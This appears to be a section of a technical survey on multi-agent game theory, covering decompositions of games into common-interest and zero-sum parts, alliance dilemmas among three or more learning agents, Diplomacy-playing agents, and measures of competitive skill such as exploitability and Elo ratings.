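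Rong and Halpern describe how to build side payments into a game. Each player names a pair of actions, a transfer, and its own backup action. If both name the same pair and transfer, a trusted third party carries out the deal. If not, each plays its backup. Hughes and colleagues cite a similar arrangement for learning agents, using an algorithm called Coco-Q. Agents using it on small grids reached the highest total payoff once they could sign binding contracts and pay each other.

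Kalai and Kalai proved that the coco value is the only rule that meets a short list of requirements. For example, gaining an extra action should never reduce a player's share, and a player who gets at least as much as the other in every outcome should also get at least as much from the agreement. But the coco value describes what players could agree on, so it does not predict what they will do when agreements can't be enforced.

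Splitting a game into common-interest and zero-sum parts also assumes that a point is worth the same to both players. Suppose Alice wins 100 in matching pennies if the pennies match, and Bob wins 1 if they don't. This game is strictly competitive, yet its common-interest part is 50 when the pennies match and 0.5 when they don't. The coco value is about (74.75, 25.25), so Bob should let Alice win in return for 25.25. This is sensible if the payoffs are dollars. But if they are the rewards of two agents that can't transfer rewards to each other, the large common interest is just an artifact of the larger scale of Alice's rewards.

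### Where the split misleads

Even when the scales match, the sizes of the two parts are a poor guide to what the players will do. In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has damaged two identical pieces of luggage, and each owner claims any amount from $2 to $100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays both in full. If they differ, the owner who claimed less gets that amount plus $2, and the other owner gets the same amount minus $2. The common-interest part is the lower claim, which can be as much as $100, while the zero-sum part is never more than $2.

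Yet the zero-sum part, though small, determines the incentives. If both owners plan to claim the same amount, either can undercut the other by $1, which lowers the common-interest part by $1 but wins $2 in the zero-sum part. The only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Rong and Halpern report a contest in which 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies. Thirty-seven claimed $90 or more. Only three claimed $2, and they did about as badly as anyone who entered. Claiming $2 guarantees at least $2, but it earns just $4 against someone who claims $90. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game can also fail to exploit a poor opponent, but here it gives up the chance to do well alongside a cooperative one.

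A deeper objection, from Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, is that the split can show a conflict where there is none. In one of their examples, each player gets 1 for its first action and −1 for its second, whatever the other does, so neither can affect the other's payoff. But when the row player picks its first action and the column player its second, the payoffs are 1 and −1, and the split assigns them entirely to the zero-sum part because it counts a difference in payoffs as a conflict.

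Candogan and colleagues prefer to sort payoffs by what they do to the players' incentives. Their decomposition has three parts:

- The nonstrategic part depends only on what the other players do, so a player cannot change it.
- The potential part gives each player the same incentives as some common-interest game.
- The harmonic part contains conflicts like those in rock, paper, scissors, where players can go round in circles, each in turn switching to a better action.

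Adding a nonstrategic payoff changes only the first of the three parts, whereas in the simple split it changes both the common-interest part and the zero-sum part.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results are surprising. The harmonic part is zero, and the players have the same incentives as in this common-interest game, where one number gives both players' payoff:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
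| Cooperate | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | 2 | 3 |

Switching to defection gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, exactly as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this game mutual defection is the best outcome for both players. The two games differ only in the nonstrategic part of their payoffs, which no player takes into account when choosing its own action. Candogan and colleagues show that in any game with at least one pure-strategy equilibrium, changing the nonstrategic part alone can make the pure-strategy equilibria the game's only Pareto-optimal outcomes.

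Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, divide a game more finely, into four parts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's payoff is the sum of:

- a nonstrategic part, 4 if the other player cooperates and 0.5 if it defects,
- a part that depends only on the player's own action, −0.75 for cooperating and +0.75 for defecting,
- a common-interest part, −0.25 if the actions match and +0.25 if they differ,
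- a zero-sum part, which is 0 in every cell.

For two cooperators, this gives 4 − 0.75 − 0.25 = 3. The zero-sum part is now empty, although the simple split put payoffs of up to 2.5 in it. In rock, paper, scissors, by contrast, all the payoffs are in the zero-sum part.

These parts also show what separates a social dilemma from a zero-sum game. Let g be the average amount a player gains when the other cooperates instead of defecting, and let c be the average cost to a player of cooperating itself. In a symmetric game with two actions,

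g = (R + T − S − P)/2 and c = (T − R + P − S)/2,

so g − c = R − P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection exactly when a player's cooperation is worth more to the other than it costs the player.

| Game | g | c | R − P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Any symmetric constant-sum game | same as c | same as g | 0 |

In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, cooperating raises a player's own payoff against one of the other player's actions and lowers it by the same amount against the other action, so its average effect on that payoff is zero. In a constant-sum game, the other player gains exactly what the cooperating player loses by cooperating.

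The simple split into zero-sum and common-interest parts still helps predict whether learning will be stable. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, study multiplicative weights, a learning rule in which each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned and favours the actions with the highest totals. They track whether a small region of starting totals grows in volume as the players learn. The zero-sum part of the game expands the region, the common-interest part shrinks it, and the overall effect is the sum of the two. Where the zero-sum part dominates strongly enough, the system is chaotic, so a difference as small as a rounding error can grow until two runs of the same experiment look nothing alike. An "optimistic" version of the rule, which gives extra weight to the latest payoffs, tends to reverse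 these effects. Cheung and Tao also identify changes to the payoffs that don't affect the volume, so their method accounts for some of what Candogan and colleagues object to.

### The same incentives with and without a dilemma

The donation game separates incentives from interests more cleanly than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. Each player can pay 1 to give the other 3. If both pay, each ends up with 2. Now reduce the gift to 1, so that the other player receives exactly what the giver pays:

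| | Donation game: cooperate | Donation game: defect | Zero-sum version: cooperate | Zero-sum version: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The first game is a strict social dilemma, with R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0. The second is zero-sum. In both, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Candogan and colleagues use the second game, with its actions relabelled, as an example of a zero-sum game that is also a potential game. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that in almost all two-player games with the incentives of both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game, each player has one action that is strictly best whatever the other does, as defecting is in these two games.

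The row player's payoffs in the two games differ by 2 when the column player cooperates and are the same when it defects. Tewolde explains that adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's action changes the payoffs of all a player's options equally, so the player's best response stays the same. The two games therefore have the same equilibrium.

They also produce the same learning. Let p be the probability that the row player cooperates and q the probability that the column player does. The row player's average payoff is:

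- 3q − p in the donation game,
- q − p in the zero-sum version.

A gradient learner changes its policy in the direction that raises its own average payoff, and an independent learner treats the other player's policy as fixed. The slope of the learner's payoff with respect to p is −1 in both games, so if the two learners start from the same policies and use the same step size, they follow the same path to defection.

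| Probability that each player cooperates | Each player's payoff in the donation game | Each player's payoff in the zero-sum version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the donation game, both learners' payoffs fall with every learning step, although each learner's step would have raised its own payoff if the other had not changed its policy. In the zero-sum version, neither learner loses anything. An observer could not tell from the agents' actions alone which game they were playing.

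The match is exact only when the learners can calculate their slopes. Agents that estimate them from sampled rewards will get noisier results in the donation game, where the other player's choice changes their reward by 3 instead of 1, though the average update from any given pair of policies is still the same. Hughes and colleagues point out that no theorem guarantees reinforcement learning will find the equilibrium of a social dilemma, though experiments suggest that independent learners reliably do.

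Repetition breaks the match between the two games if agents can respond to earlier rounds. If the other player uses tit-for-tat and future rewards are discounted by γ, cooperating in the donation game gives up 1 now and brings back 3 in the next round, worth 3γ today, so it is worthwhile if γ is above 1/3. In the zero-sum version, it brings back only 1, worth γ, so it is never worthwhile while γ is below 1. The other player's gift is nonstrategic in a single round because the recipient cannot influence it. Once the other player reciprocates, the gift becomes a reason to cooperate, but only in the donation game, where cooperation increases the players' total reward.

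### Experiments that vary the mixture

A designer can change how far two agents' interests agree without changing the game's rules, by making each agent's reward depend on the other's payoff. If the original payoffs are u₁ and u₂, the first agent's reward becomes u₁ + wu₂ and the second's becomes u₂ + wu₁. This multiplies the common-interest part of the original game by 1 + w and the zero-sum part by 1 − w. Only the zero-sum part remains at w = −1, the agents are selfish at w = 0, and only the common-interest part remains at w = 1.

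Behaviour need not change as smoothly as the rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs become:

| w | R | S | T | P | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | zero-sum |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 | Chicken |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | common-interest |

Defecting is the best action for every w from −1 up to 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3 the game is a form of Chicken, and above 2/3 cooperating is always best. An experiment that raised w in small steps from −1 might therefore find no change in behaviour for more than half of the range. The agents' interests would no longer be opposed, though, since both would gain from mutual cooperation at every w above −1.

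In an early experiment of this kind, *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Tampuu and colleagues trained two independent agents to play Pong and varied the reward for scoring from +1 to −1. The player who missed the ball always received −1. At +1 the game was zero-sum, and the agents learned to score. At −1 both agents were punished whenever either missed, and they learned to keep the ball in play. With a scoring reward of ρ, the rewards for each point can be split into a common-interest part of (ρ − 1)/2, which both players receive, and a zero-sum part of (ρ + 1)/2, which the scorer gains and the other player loses. At ρ = 0, the two parts are equal in size, and scoring earns no reward.

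*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents twenty environments modelled on business relationships in which firms work together to create value and compete over how to divide it. The environments fall into four groups, which centre on mutual dependence, trust and reputation, collective action, and reciprocity. Every agent's action is a single number on a continuous scale, so agents can cooperate to any degree. Four environments represent real cases, including Samsung and Sony's joint production of LCD screens and the alliance between Renault and Nissan. Pant and Yu give these models validation scores from 81.7% for Renault and Nissan to 98.3% for Samsung and Sony.

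The design keeps an environment's payoffs separate from the rewards that agents learn from. Users can choose private rewards, cooperative rewards, or an "integrated" mode that accounts for how much the agents depend on each other. Changing only the mode separates the effect of the agents' motives from that of the rules. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in every environment under all three modes, with seven random seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,720 training runs. The computing cost about $10,500. They also supply 101 policies that never change their level of cooperation, which researchers can use as fixed partners and as baselines for the trained agents.

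A fair comparison between modes uses the original payoffs in every mode. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for the group's payoff can get a higher return than a selfish agent even if both behave identically, because its reward includes the other players' payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two defectors get a reward of 1 each at w = 0 (selfish) and 2 each at w = 1 (group payoff).

The three modes run from self-interest to shared interest, so they leave out the opposed end of the range that Pong covered. Pant and Yu also place cooperation and competition at two ends of a single line, but they note that some management researchers treat them as separate dimensions. Splitting payoffs into a common-interest part and a conflict part supports treating them as separate. Multiplying every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten makes both parts ten times as large, while w stays at zero.

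## Does zero-sum still mean total opposition with three or more agents?

With three or more agents, zero-sum payoffs only mean that the whole group cannot gain together. Two agents can still gain together at a third's expense. They share an interest in forming an alliance, though they may not trust each other enough to do it.

With two players, total opposition follows from u₂ = −u₁. With a third player, the equation becomes u₂ + u₃ = −u₁, which fixes only the sum of the other two payoffs. If the first player loses 1, the others can gain ½ each. Every outcome is still Pareto-optimal, but this means only that no player can gain unless another loses. Colman's *Multi-person cooperative games* credits the sociologist Georg Simmel with noticing that a majority can outvote a member only in groups of three or more.

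### Two against one

Suppose each of three players names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they gain ½ each and the third loses 1. Otherwise, all three get 0. The game is zero-sum, yet any two players can both gain by naming each other.

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of larger games on alliances of this kind. The mathematician Arthur Copeland explained their method in his 1945 review of their book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). For every group of players, they asked how much it could guarantee itself if its members acted as one player and everyone else acted as a single opponent. This contest is a two-player zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem gives it a value. In the naming game, the value is −1 for a single player, +1 for a pair and 0 for all three together. After rescaling, every three-player zero-sum game in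 which alliances matter has these same values. With four or more players, many more sets of values are possible.

The values don't determine which pair will form. Suppose the first two players ally and take ½ each. The third player, who is losing 1, can offer the first player 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both. The second player can then make a counter-offer, and so on. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution is a set of three outcomes, in each of which two players get ½ and the other gets −1. No player has to accept less than −1, so any other division leaves at least two players with less than ½, and those two would do better to ally and split equally. Copeland suggested that an experienced player would refuse the bribe of 0.6, foreseeing that the chaos after a betrayal would leave him worse off in the end, but this doesn't follow from the payoffs alone.

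### The dummy player

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also showed that any game becomes zero-sum if you add one more player. The new player has no actions and receives the negative of everyone else's total. With a dummy added, the Prisoner's Dilemma from Melting Pot has these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3, −6 | 0, 5, −5 |
| Defect | 5, 0, −5 | 1, 1, −2 |

The payoffs in every cell now add to zero, and the first two players face the same dilemma as before. So even in a zero-sum game, if there are more than two players, any two of them can have opposed interests, identical interests or anything in between.

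A dummy can affect the game if the players can pay each other. In an example from Copeland's review, two players each pick 1 or 2. If both pick 1, they get ½ each and the dummy gets −1. Otherwise they lose 1 each and the dummy gets +2. The dummy could pay the first player 1.6 to pick 2, which would leave the first player with 0.6, the dummy with 0.4 and the second player with −1. To keep the original two-player game intact, the theory therefore has to bar the dummy from alliances. In a reinforcement learning environment, the dummy is automatically excluded from alliances as long as it has no actions and cannot transfer reward.

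The construction also explains why larger zero-sum games are hard to solve. Cai and Daskalakis, in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, point out that a method for finding equilibria in three-player zero-sum games would also find them in every two-player game, since a third player can balance the payoffs. Finding equilibria in two-player games is PPAD-complete, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games quickly, but it is not enough for zero-sum games with three or more players.

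### Matching and Odd One Out

Hughes and colleagues use the term "alliance dilemma" for a social dilemma that two players face inside a larger zero-sum game, given how the others play. In two small games that illustrate it, three players share a prize of 1, and each chooses action 0 or 1. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3.

- In Matching, a player whose action differs from the other two gets nothing, and the other two get ½ each.
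- In Odd One Out, a player whose action differs from the other two takes the whole prize.

Both games are constant-sum, and subtracting 1/3 from every payoff makes them zero-sum.

Now fix one player, so that it always chooses 0. In Matching, the other two do best if both choose 1, which leaves the fixed player with nothing. If only one of them chooses 1, that player is the odd one and gets nothing. In Odd One Out, the danger is that both choose 1 and hand the prize to the fixed player. If both choose 0 they get 1/3 each, but either could then take everything by switching to 1. Cooperating therefore means choosing 1 in Matching and 0 in Odd One Out, and the payoffs are:

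| | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | 2R and T + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | no | yes | 1 > 1/2 |
| Odd One Out | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | 2/3 < 1 |

The games Matching and Odd One Out both meet the conditions for a social dilemma. Matching is a strict dilemma driven by fear, and Odd One Out is a non-strict one driven by greed.

Independent learners fail in both games. Let c be the probability that the other player cooperates. In Matching, cooperating earns c/2 and defecting earns c/2 + (1 − c)/3, so defecting is better unless the other player is certain to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues found that two gradient learners ended up copying the fixed player, for 1/3 each, from every starting point except the ideal one. In Odd One Out, cooperating earns c/3 and defecting earns c. The learners moved towards never matching the fixed player, which then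 won everything. They would have averaged 3/8 each if both had matched it three quarters of the time, and could have had ½ each by taking turns to win.

When all three players learn, Odd One Out has a different bad outcome. One player settles on 0, another on 1, and the third on either. The third player cannot win while the other two keep their choices, but its own choice decides which of them wins.

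### How common are alliance dilemmas?

Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games of the same form, with p and q drawn at random between 0 and 1. A player who chooses 1 alone gets p, a player who chooses 0 alone gets q, and the other two split the rest. For each game, they tried 11 fixed policies for one player, from always choosing 1 to always choosing 0, and checked whether the other two faced a social dilemma. This happened in 54% of the games, and they report that 12% of those contained a strict dilemma. Dilemmas were more common when the fixed policy was more predictable.

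A short calculation gives nearly the same share. If p and q are both above 1/3, being the odd one is better than a three-way tie, as in Odd One Out, and a player who always chooses 0 creates a dilemma of greed for the others. If both are below 1/3, being the odd one is worse than a tie, as in Matching, and the dilemma is one of fear. If one is above 1/3 and the other below, being alone is better with one action than with the other, and no fixed policy creates a dilemma. The first case covers 4/9 of the possible values and the second 1/9, so the exact share is 5/9, or about 56%.

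Only the second case gives strict dilemmas, so they should make up 11% of all games and 20% of those with a dilemma. The reported 12% is probably a share of all 1,000 games.

The paper's main text almost certainly misprints the values of p and q for two games. It gives p = 0 and q = 1 for Matching, and p = 1 and q = 0 for Odd One Out. By the games' verbal rules, Matching has p = q = 0 and Odd One Out has p = q = 1, and the appendix also gives p = q = 1 for Odd One Out. The calculation also shows that neither pair of values in the main text produces a dilemma.

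These percentages apply to one small family of symmetric games with uniformly random payoffs. They show that alliance dilemmas don't require a carefully chosen example, but they don't show how often such dilemmas arise in larger environments.

### What can one player still guarantee?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent. With three players, two can break this guarantee by allying against the third.

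If all three players in Matching toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and average 1/3 each. If two of them instead follow the same secret coin toss, the third player is the odd one out half the time, whatever it does, and averages 1/6. The allies average 5/12 each. Their shared random signal gains each of them 1/12 a round, although such a signal gives no advantage in a two-player zero-sum game.

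*Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) considers allies who can agree on probabilities beforehand but have to randomize separately. In Matching (which the paper calls "odd man out", with payoffs on a different scale), such allies cannot hold a well-informed opponent below 1/3. If both always choose 1, for example, the third player can choose 1 too. In Odd One Out, the allies don't need to randomize. One always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, so the third player matches one of them and never wins.

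A three-player version of rock, paper, scissors falls between these two games. If exactly two players choose the same item, each pays 1 to the third, and otherwise nobody pays. The symmetric equilibrium is worth 0 to everyone. Two allies who randomize separately can hold the third player to −1/2 by having one always play rock while the other tosses a coin between paper and scissors. If they randomize together, choosing each of the three pairs of different items equally often, they can hold the third player to −2/3. Buck and colleagues also proved that in a simplified three-player form of Guts poker, allies who randomize separately cannot force any loss on the third player.

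In zero-sum games with three or more agents, the payoff a player can guarantee itself depends partly on how well the others can coordinate. Giving agents a shared signal or a private channel can change what an alliance can achieve, even if the payoffs stay the same.

### Gifting

Matching and Odd One Out last only one move, but Hughes and colleagues also built a longer game, Gifting, in which three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player must either give a chip of its own colour to another player or discard it. The game ends after 15 turns, when nobody has any chips of their own colour left. The player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

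If everyone discards, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. If two players give each other their chips while the third discards, the two get 1/2 each. But if one gives and the other only takes, the taker wins alone. Treated as a single choice between giving everything and giving nothing, this is a social dilemma with R = 1/2, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 1/3, with both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). Always discarding is an equilibrium, because an unreturned gift only helps a rival.

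The researchers first trained three independent learners in ten runs with different random seeds. The agents gave some chips away at the start, when their behaviour was mostly random, but they soon stopped, and every game became a three-way draw.

They then replaced the second player with a bot that copied the first player. The first player learned to give its chips to the bot, and the two shared the prize. The third player's choices no longer affected its reward, so they began to drift at random. The learning algorithm could therefore find the alliance when a partner was sure to reciprocate, and three learners had failed because none of them had such a partner.

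In the next experiments, agents could sign contracts. At each step, an agent could name a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two agents made matching offers, the environment forced both to carry them out. Two agents with this ability consistently shared the prize and shut out a third agent without it. When all three could sign contracts, their rewards became erratic as they competed to be in the winning pair. They discarded fewer chips, and agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

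Binding contracts remove the need for trust, so the researchers also tried a weaker kind. An agent had six steps to keep its promise and lost 1 if it failed. Learning was harder this time. Untrained agents break most of their promises, so they quickly learn never to sign. To get past this stage, the researchers made agents offer a randomly chosen contract with a probability of at least one half during training. The agents first signed contracts to discard together, and later discovered contracts to exchange gifts. They gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because some agents still broke their promises. (The penalty goes to nobody, so with it the game is no longer exactly constant-sum.)

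Hughes and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning can use an institution that supports cooperation but cannot create one from nothing. The experiments support the first claim better than the second, since they tested only one learning algorithm in one toy game. Each ally gained 1/6 compared with the three-way draw, at the expense of the excluded player, who lost 1/3.

### Networks of two-player contests

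Some of the two-player guarantees return if the players only ever interact in pairs. In a network game, each player takes part in one or more two-player games, uses the same strategy in all of them and adds up the payoffs. Cai and colleagues studied networks in which all the players' payoffs add to zero. In these games:

- Linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently.
- A shared random signal is as useless as it is with two players, because the players can discard it and still be in equilibrium.
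- If every player uses a no-regret learning rule, meaning one that does about as well in the long run as the best single action would have done, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

In a network of two-player games, the shared signal no longer helps because a player's average payoff depends only on how often each opponent chooses each action. In Matching, the average payoff also depends on how often the two opponents choose particular actions together, so Matching cannot be such a network.

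Other guarantees fail even here. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, player b stands between players a and c. Player a can only play heads, while b and c can play heads or tails. Player a wins 1 from b if they match and pays b 1 if they don't. Player b wins 1 from c if they match and pays c 1 if they don't. Suppose c plays heads. If b plays tails, b wins 1 from a and loses 1 to c. If b plays heads, the reverse happens. Either way b breaks even, so it has no reason to prefer one to the other, but its choice moves a point between a and c:

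| b's strategy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows are equilibria, so the payoffs to a and c depend on which equilibrium is played. Player a would benefit from rewarding b for tossing the coin, so an alliance between them is still possible. Player c can guarantee 0 by tossing a coin, but no equilibrium includes this safe strategy, because b would then do best to play tails, and c would do better to switch to heads.

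With three or more players, the equilibria of a zero-sum game need not be interchangeable. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a wins 1 from b if they match, b wins 1 from c if they match, and c wins 1 from a if they match. If a pair differs, the other player wins 1 instead. All playing heads is an equilibrium, and so is all playing tails. But if a plays tails while b and c play heads, c loses 2 and could win 2 by switching. Players who each pick an equilibrium on their own can therefore end up with a combination of strategies that is not an equilibrium.

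The payoffs need to cancel only across the whole network. In another example, several evaders each choose an exit. Each exit belongs to one inspector, who can watch only one of their exits at a time. An evader who gets through wins a point; otherwise, the inspector at that exit wins the point. The points across the network always add up to the number of evaders, but the total for one evader and one inspector can vary. Cai and Daskalakis proved that any such network can be rewritten so that every pair plays a constant-sum game, without changing anyone's payoff in any outcome.

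Rescaling one player's payoffs turns a zero-sum game into a strictly competitive one. This doesn't change the game's equilibria if the two players face nobody else, but it can in a network, where each player adds up payoffs from several games and the scale of each game determines how much it matters compared with the others. Cai and Daskalakis showed that finding an equilibrium in a network of strictly competitive games is PPAD-complete, as hard as in games with no zero-sum structure.

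The eight-player version of Running With Scissors is close to a network of this kind, except that agents choose whom to fight and can change their inventories between encounters. Every encounter is a zero-sum game between two players, so the whole environment is zero-sum. Agapiou and colleagues note that alliances are possible in principle, as in any zero-sum game with more than two players, but that this environment gives little room for them. Agents earn rewards only in two-player encounters, and there seems to be no way to collude.

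The payoffs may explain this. Whatever one ally wins from the other cancels out, so an alliance can profit only by taking points from outsiders. But an outsider can hold every attacker to zero by keeping one item of each kind, whatever the attackers have agreed. Allies could still help each other against outsiders who favour one item, perhaps by collecting the items those outsiders need.

Extra players give an agent a choice of opponent. In one test, an agent joins seven bots, of which about two thirds always play rock and the rest switch to scissors after two encounters. Paper beats rock but loses to scissors, so the agent has to watch what each bot has collected before attacking.

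### Teams

In a game between two fixed teams, agents share interests with their teammates and oppose the other team, provided that teammates receive the same reward and the two teams' rewards sum to zero. Melting Pot's Paintball environments follow this design. Red and blue teams paint the ground in their own colours, which makes them stronger on it and slows their opponents. In one version, they try to capture each other's flag, and every member of the winning team receives the same payoff. In the other, they fight for control of a hill in the middle of the map.

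Such a game does test cooperation, but without any temptation to defect. In some of the Paintball tests, a team that has trained together plays against strangers. In others, a single trained agent joins a team of strangers and has to coordinate with them from the start. Hughes and colleagues point out that fixed teams leave out the problem of forming a team, because no agent has to decide whom to trust or when to change sides.

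Treating each team as one player and applying the minimax theorem works only if teammates can randomize together. In Matching with two of the players as a permanent team, the lone player can guarantee itself only 1/6, but teammates who randomize separately cannot hold it below 1/3, so no single value can be secured by both sides. If the teammates share a secret coin, they can hold the lone player to the 1/6 it can guarantee itself, and the theorem applies.

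Adding a third team makes the problem even harder. Cai and Daskalakis considered networks with up to three teams, in which teammates have common interests and play zero-sum games against members of other teams. Finding an equilibrium in these networks is again PPAD-complete.

### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is constant-sum if the players compete for a fixed prize, yet a player who refuses every alliance has little chance of winning. Seven players command armies and fleets, and the first to control 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended position usually needs support, often from another player's unit. Players negotiate alliances in private before each move, but their promises aren't binding, and they all reveal their written orders at once.

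In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy by self-play, without human data. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version without messages, its strategy was incompatible with the strategies of agents that had learned from human games. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the full game has several equilibria and that self-play may not be enough to master it. An agent can play its part in one equilibrium well and still do badly among players who follow another.

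In 2022, the same company, by then called Meta, presented Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning algorithm and negotiated with people in English. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Because Cicero learned from records of human games and conversations, it did not solve the problem of learning lasting and adaptable alliances without human data, which Hughes and colleagues had described as open two years earlier.

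## How is competitive skill measured in zero-sum environments?

Good play in a zero-sum game can mean using a strategy that is hard to exploit, so that even the best possible opponent gains little against it, or one that wins by a lot against the opponents it actually meets. In rock-paper-scissors with ten points for a win, choosing each move with equal probability is perfect by the first standard but can do badly by the second. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it averages zero points a round, while always playing paper wins ten.

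A player's tournament score depends on the opponents as well as the strategy. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 10 points, a loss −10 and a tie zero. Against six opponents who always play rock, two who always play paper and two who always play scissors, a player who always chooses paper averages (60 + 0 − 20)/10 = 4 points. If the six rock players switch to scissors, that average falls to −8. A player who chooses the three items equally often averages zero in both cases. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) shows the same effect in a variant of the game in which both players lose if they choose the same item. When most of the competing mixtures are close to paper, scissors gets the highest average score. Melting Pot's scores on its competitive environments also depend on the opponents, because agents are scored against a fixed set.

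### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to its worst-case opponent, compared with the value of the game. For a row player with mixed strategy x, payoff matrix A and game value v, it is:

exploitability(x) = v − min_y xᵀAy

Take a player who chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. An opponent's average winnings are:

- with rock, 10(0.2 − 0.3) = −1,
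- with paper, 10(0.5 − 0.2) = 3,
- with scissors, 10(0.3 − 0.5) = −2.

The opponent's best reply is paper, which wins an average of 3 points a round. The value of the game is 0, so the strategy's exploitability is also 3 points a round. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 10, the maximum.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) defines the exploitability of a pair of strategies, one for each player, as the average of the two players' shortfalls. The game's value is v for one player and −v for the other, so it cancels out. You can therefore calculate exploitability without knowing the value, by adding what a best-responding opponent wins against each strategy and dividing by two.

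They also found that the two kinds of good play diverged in Leduc poker. Best-responding opponents won a total of 4.78 chips over the two seats from an agent trained for 100,000 episodes with a standard reinforcement learning method, slightly more than the 4.74 they won from an agent that acted at random. Yet the trained agent lost only 0.72 chips a game to a near-equilibrium agent whose exploitability was about 0.00001. The near-equilibrium agent won about 30% of what the best-responding opponents averaged per game, because its strategy protects it against every opponent rather than targeting a particular opponent's mistakes.

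Exploitability also cannot always distinguish strong programs from weak ones. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns, since both lose every game to a best-responding opponent. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a winning strategy.

### Training an opponent to attack

An exact calculation requires finding the best reply at every point where the opponent might have to decide. This is barely feasible for two-player limit poker, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers can instead freeze the agent and train an opponent to beat it. Because the agent no longer changes, the opponent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Littman trained challengers against his soccer-playing agents this way in 1994. Timbers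 and colleagues added a search through possible continuations of the game, in which the opponent can look up how the frozen agent would act.

The opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. In small games where the exact exploitability is known, opponents that used neural networks found between 86% and 97% of it. Failed attacks are harder to interpret, because the program may be robust or the attack may be too weak. In chess, an opponent learned to beat an early version of a program trained in the style of AlphaZero, but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

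### Elo ratings and cycles

Contests between many agents usually end in a table of ratings. The best-known system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, gives each player i a single number rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above their opponent has a predicted 76% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points above has a 91% chance. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − predicted chance of winning), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K is typically 16 or 32. With K = 32, the winner gains 16 points if the players were rated equally and 29 if the opponent was rated 400 points higher.

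A single number per player can only rank players from weakest to strongest. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, and meet equally often, all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts that each player has a 50% chance of winning any game, although the result of every game is certain.

Such cycles also occur among strong programs. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) fitted Elo ratings to results from eight Go programs. Three of the programs formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo with a value network (which judges positions), a version with a policy network (which proposes moves), and an older program called Zen.

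| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. An extended version, which gives each player a few extra numbers to describe which opponents it does unusually well against, predicts win probabilities of 72%, 98% and 55%.

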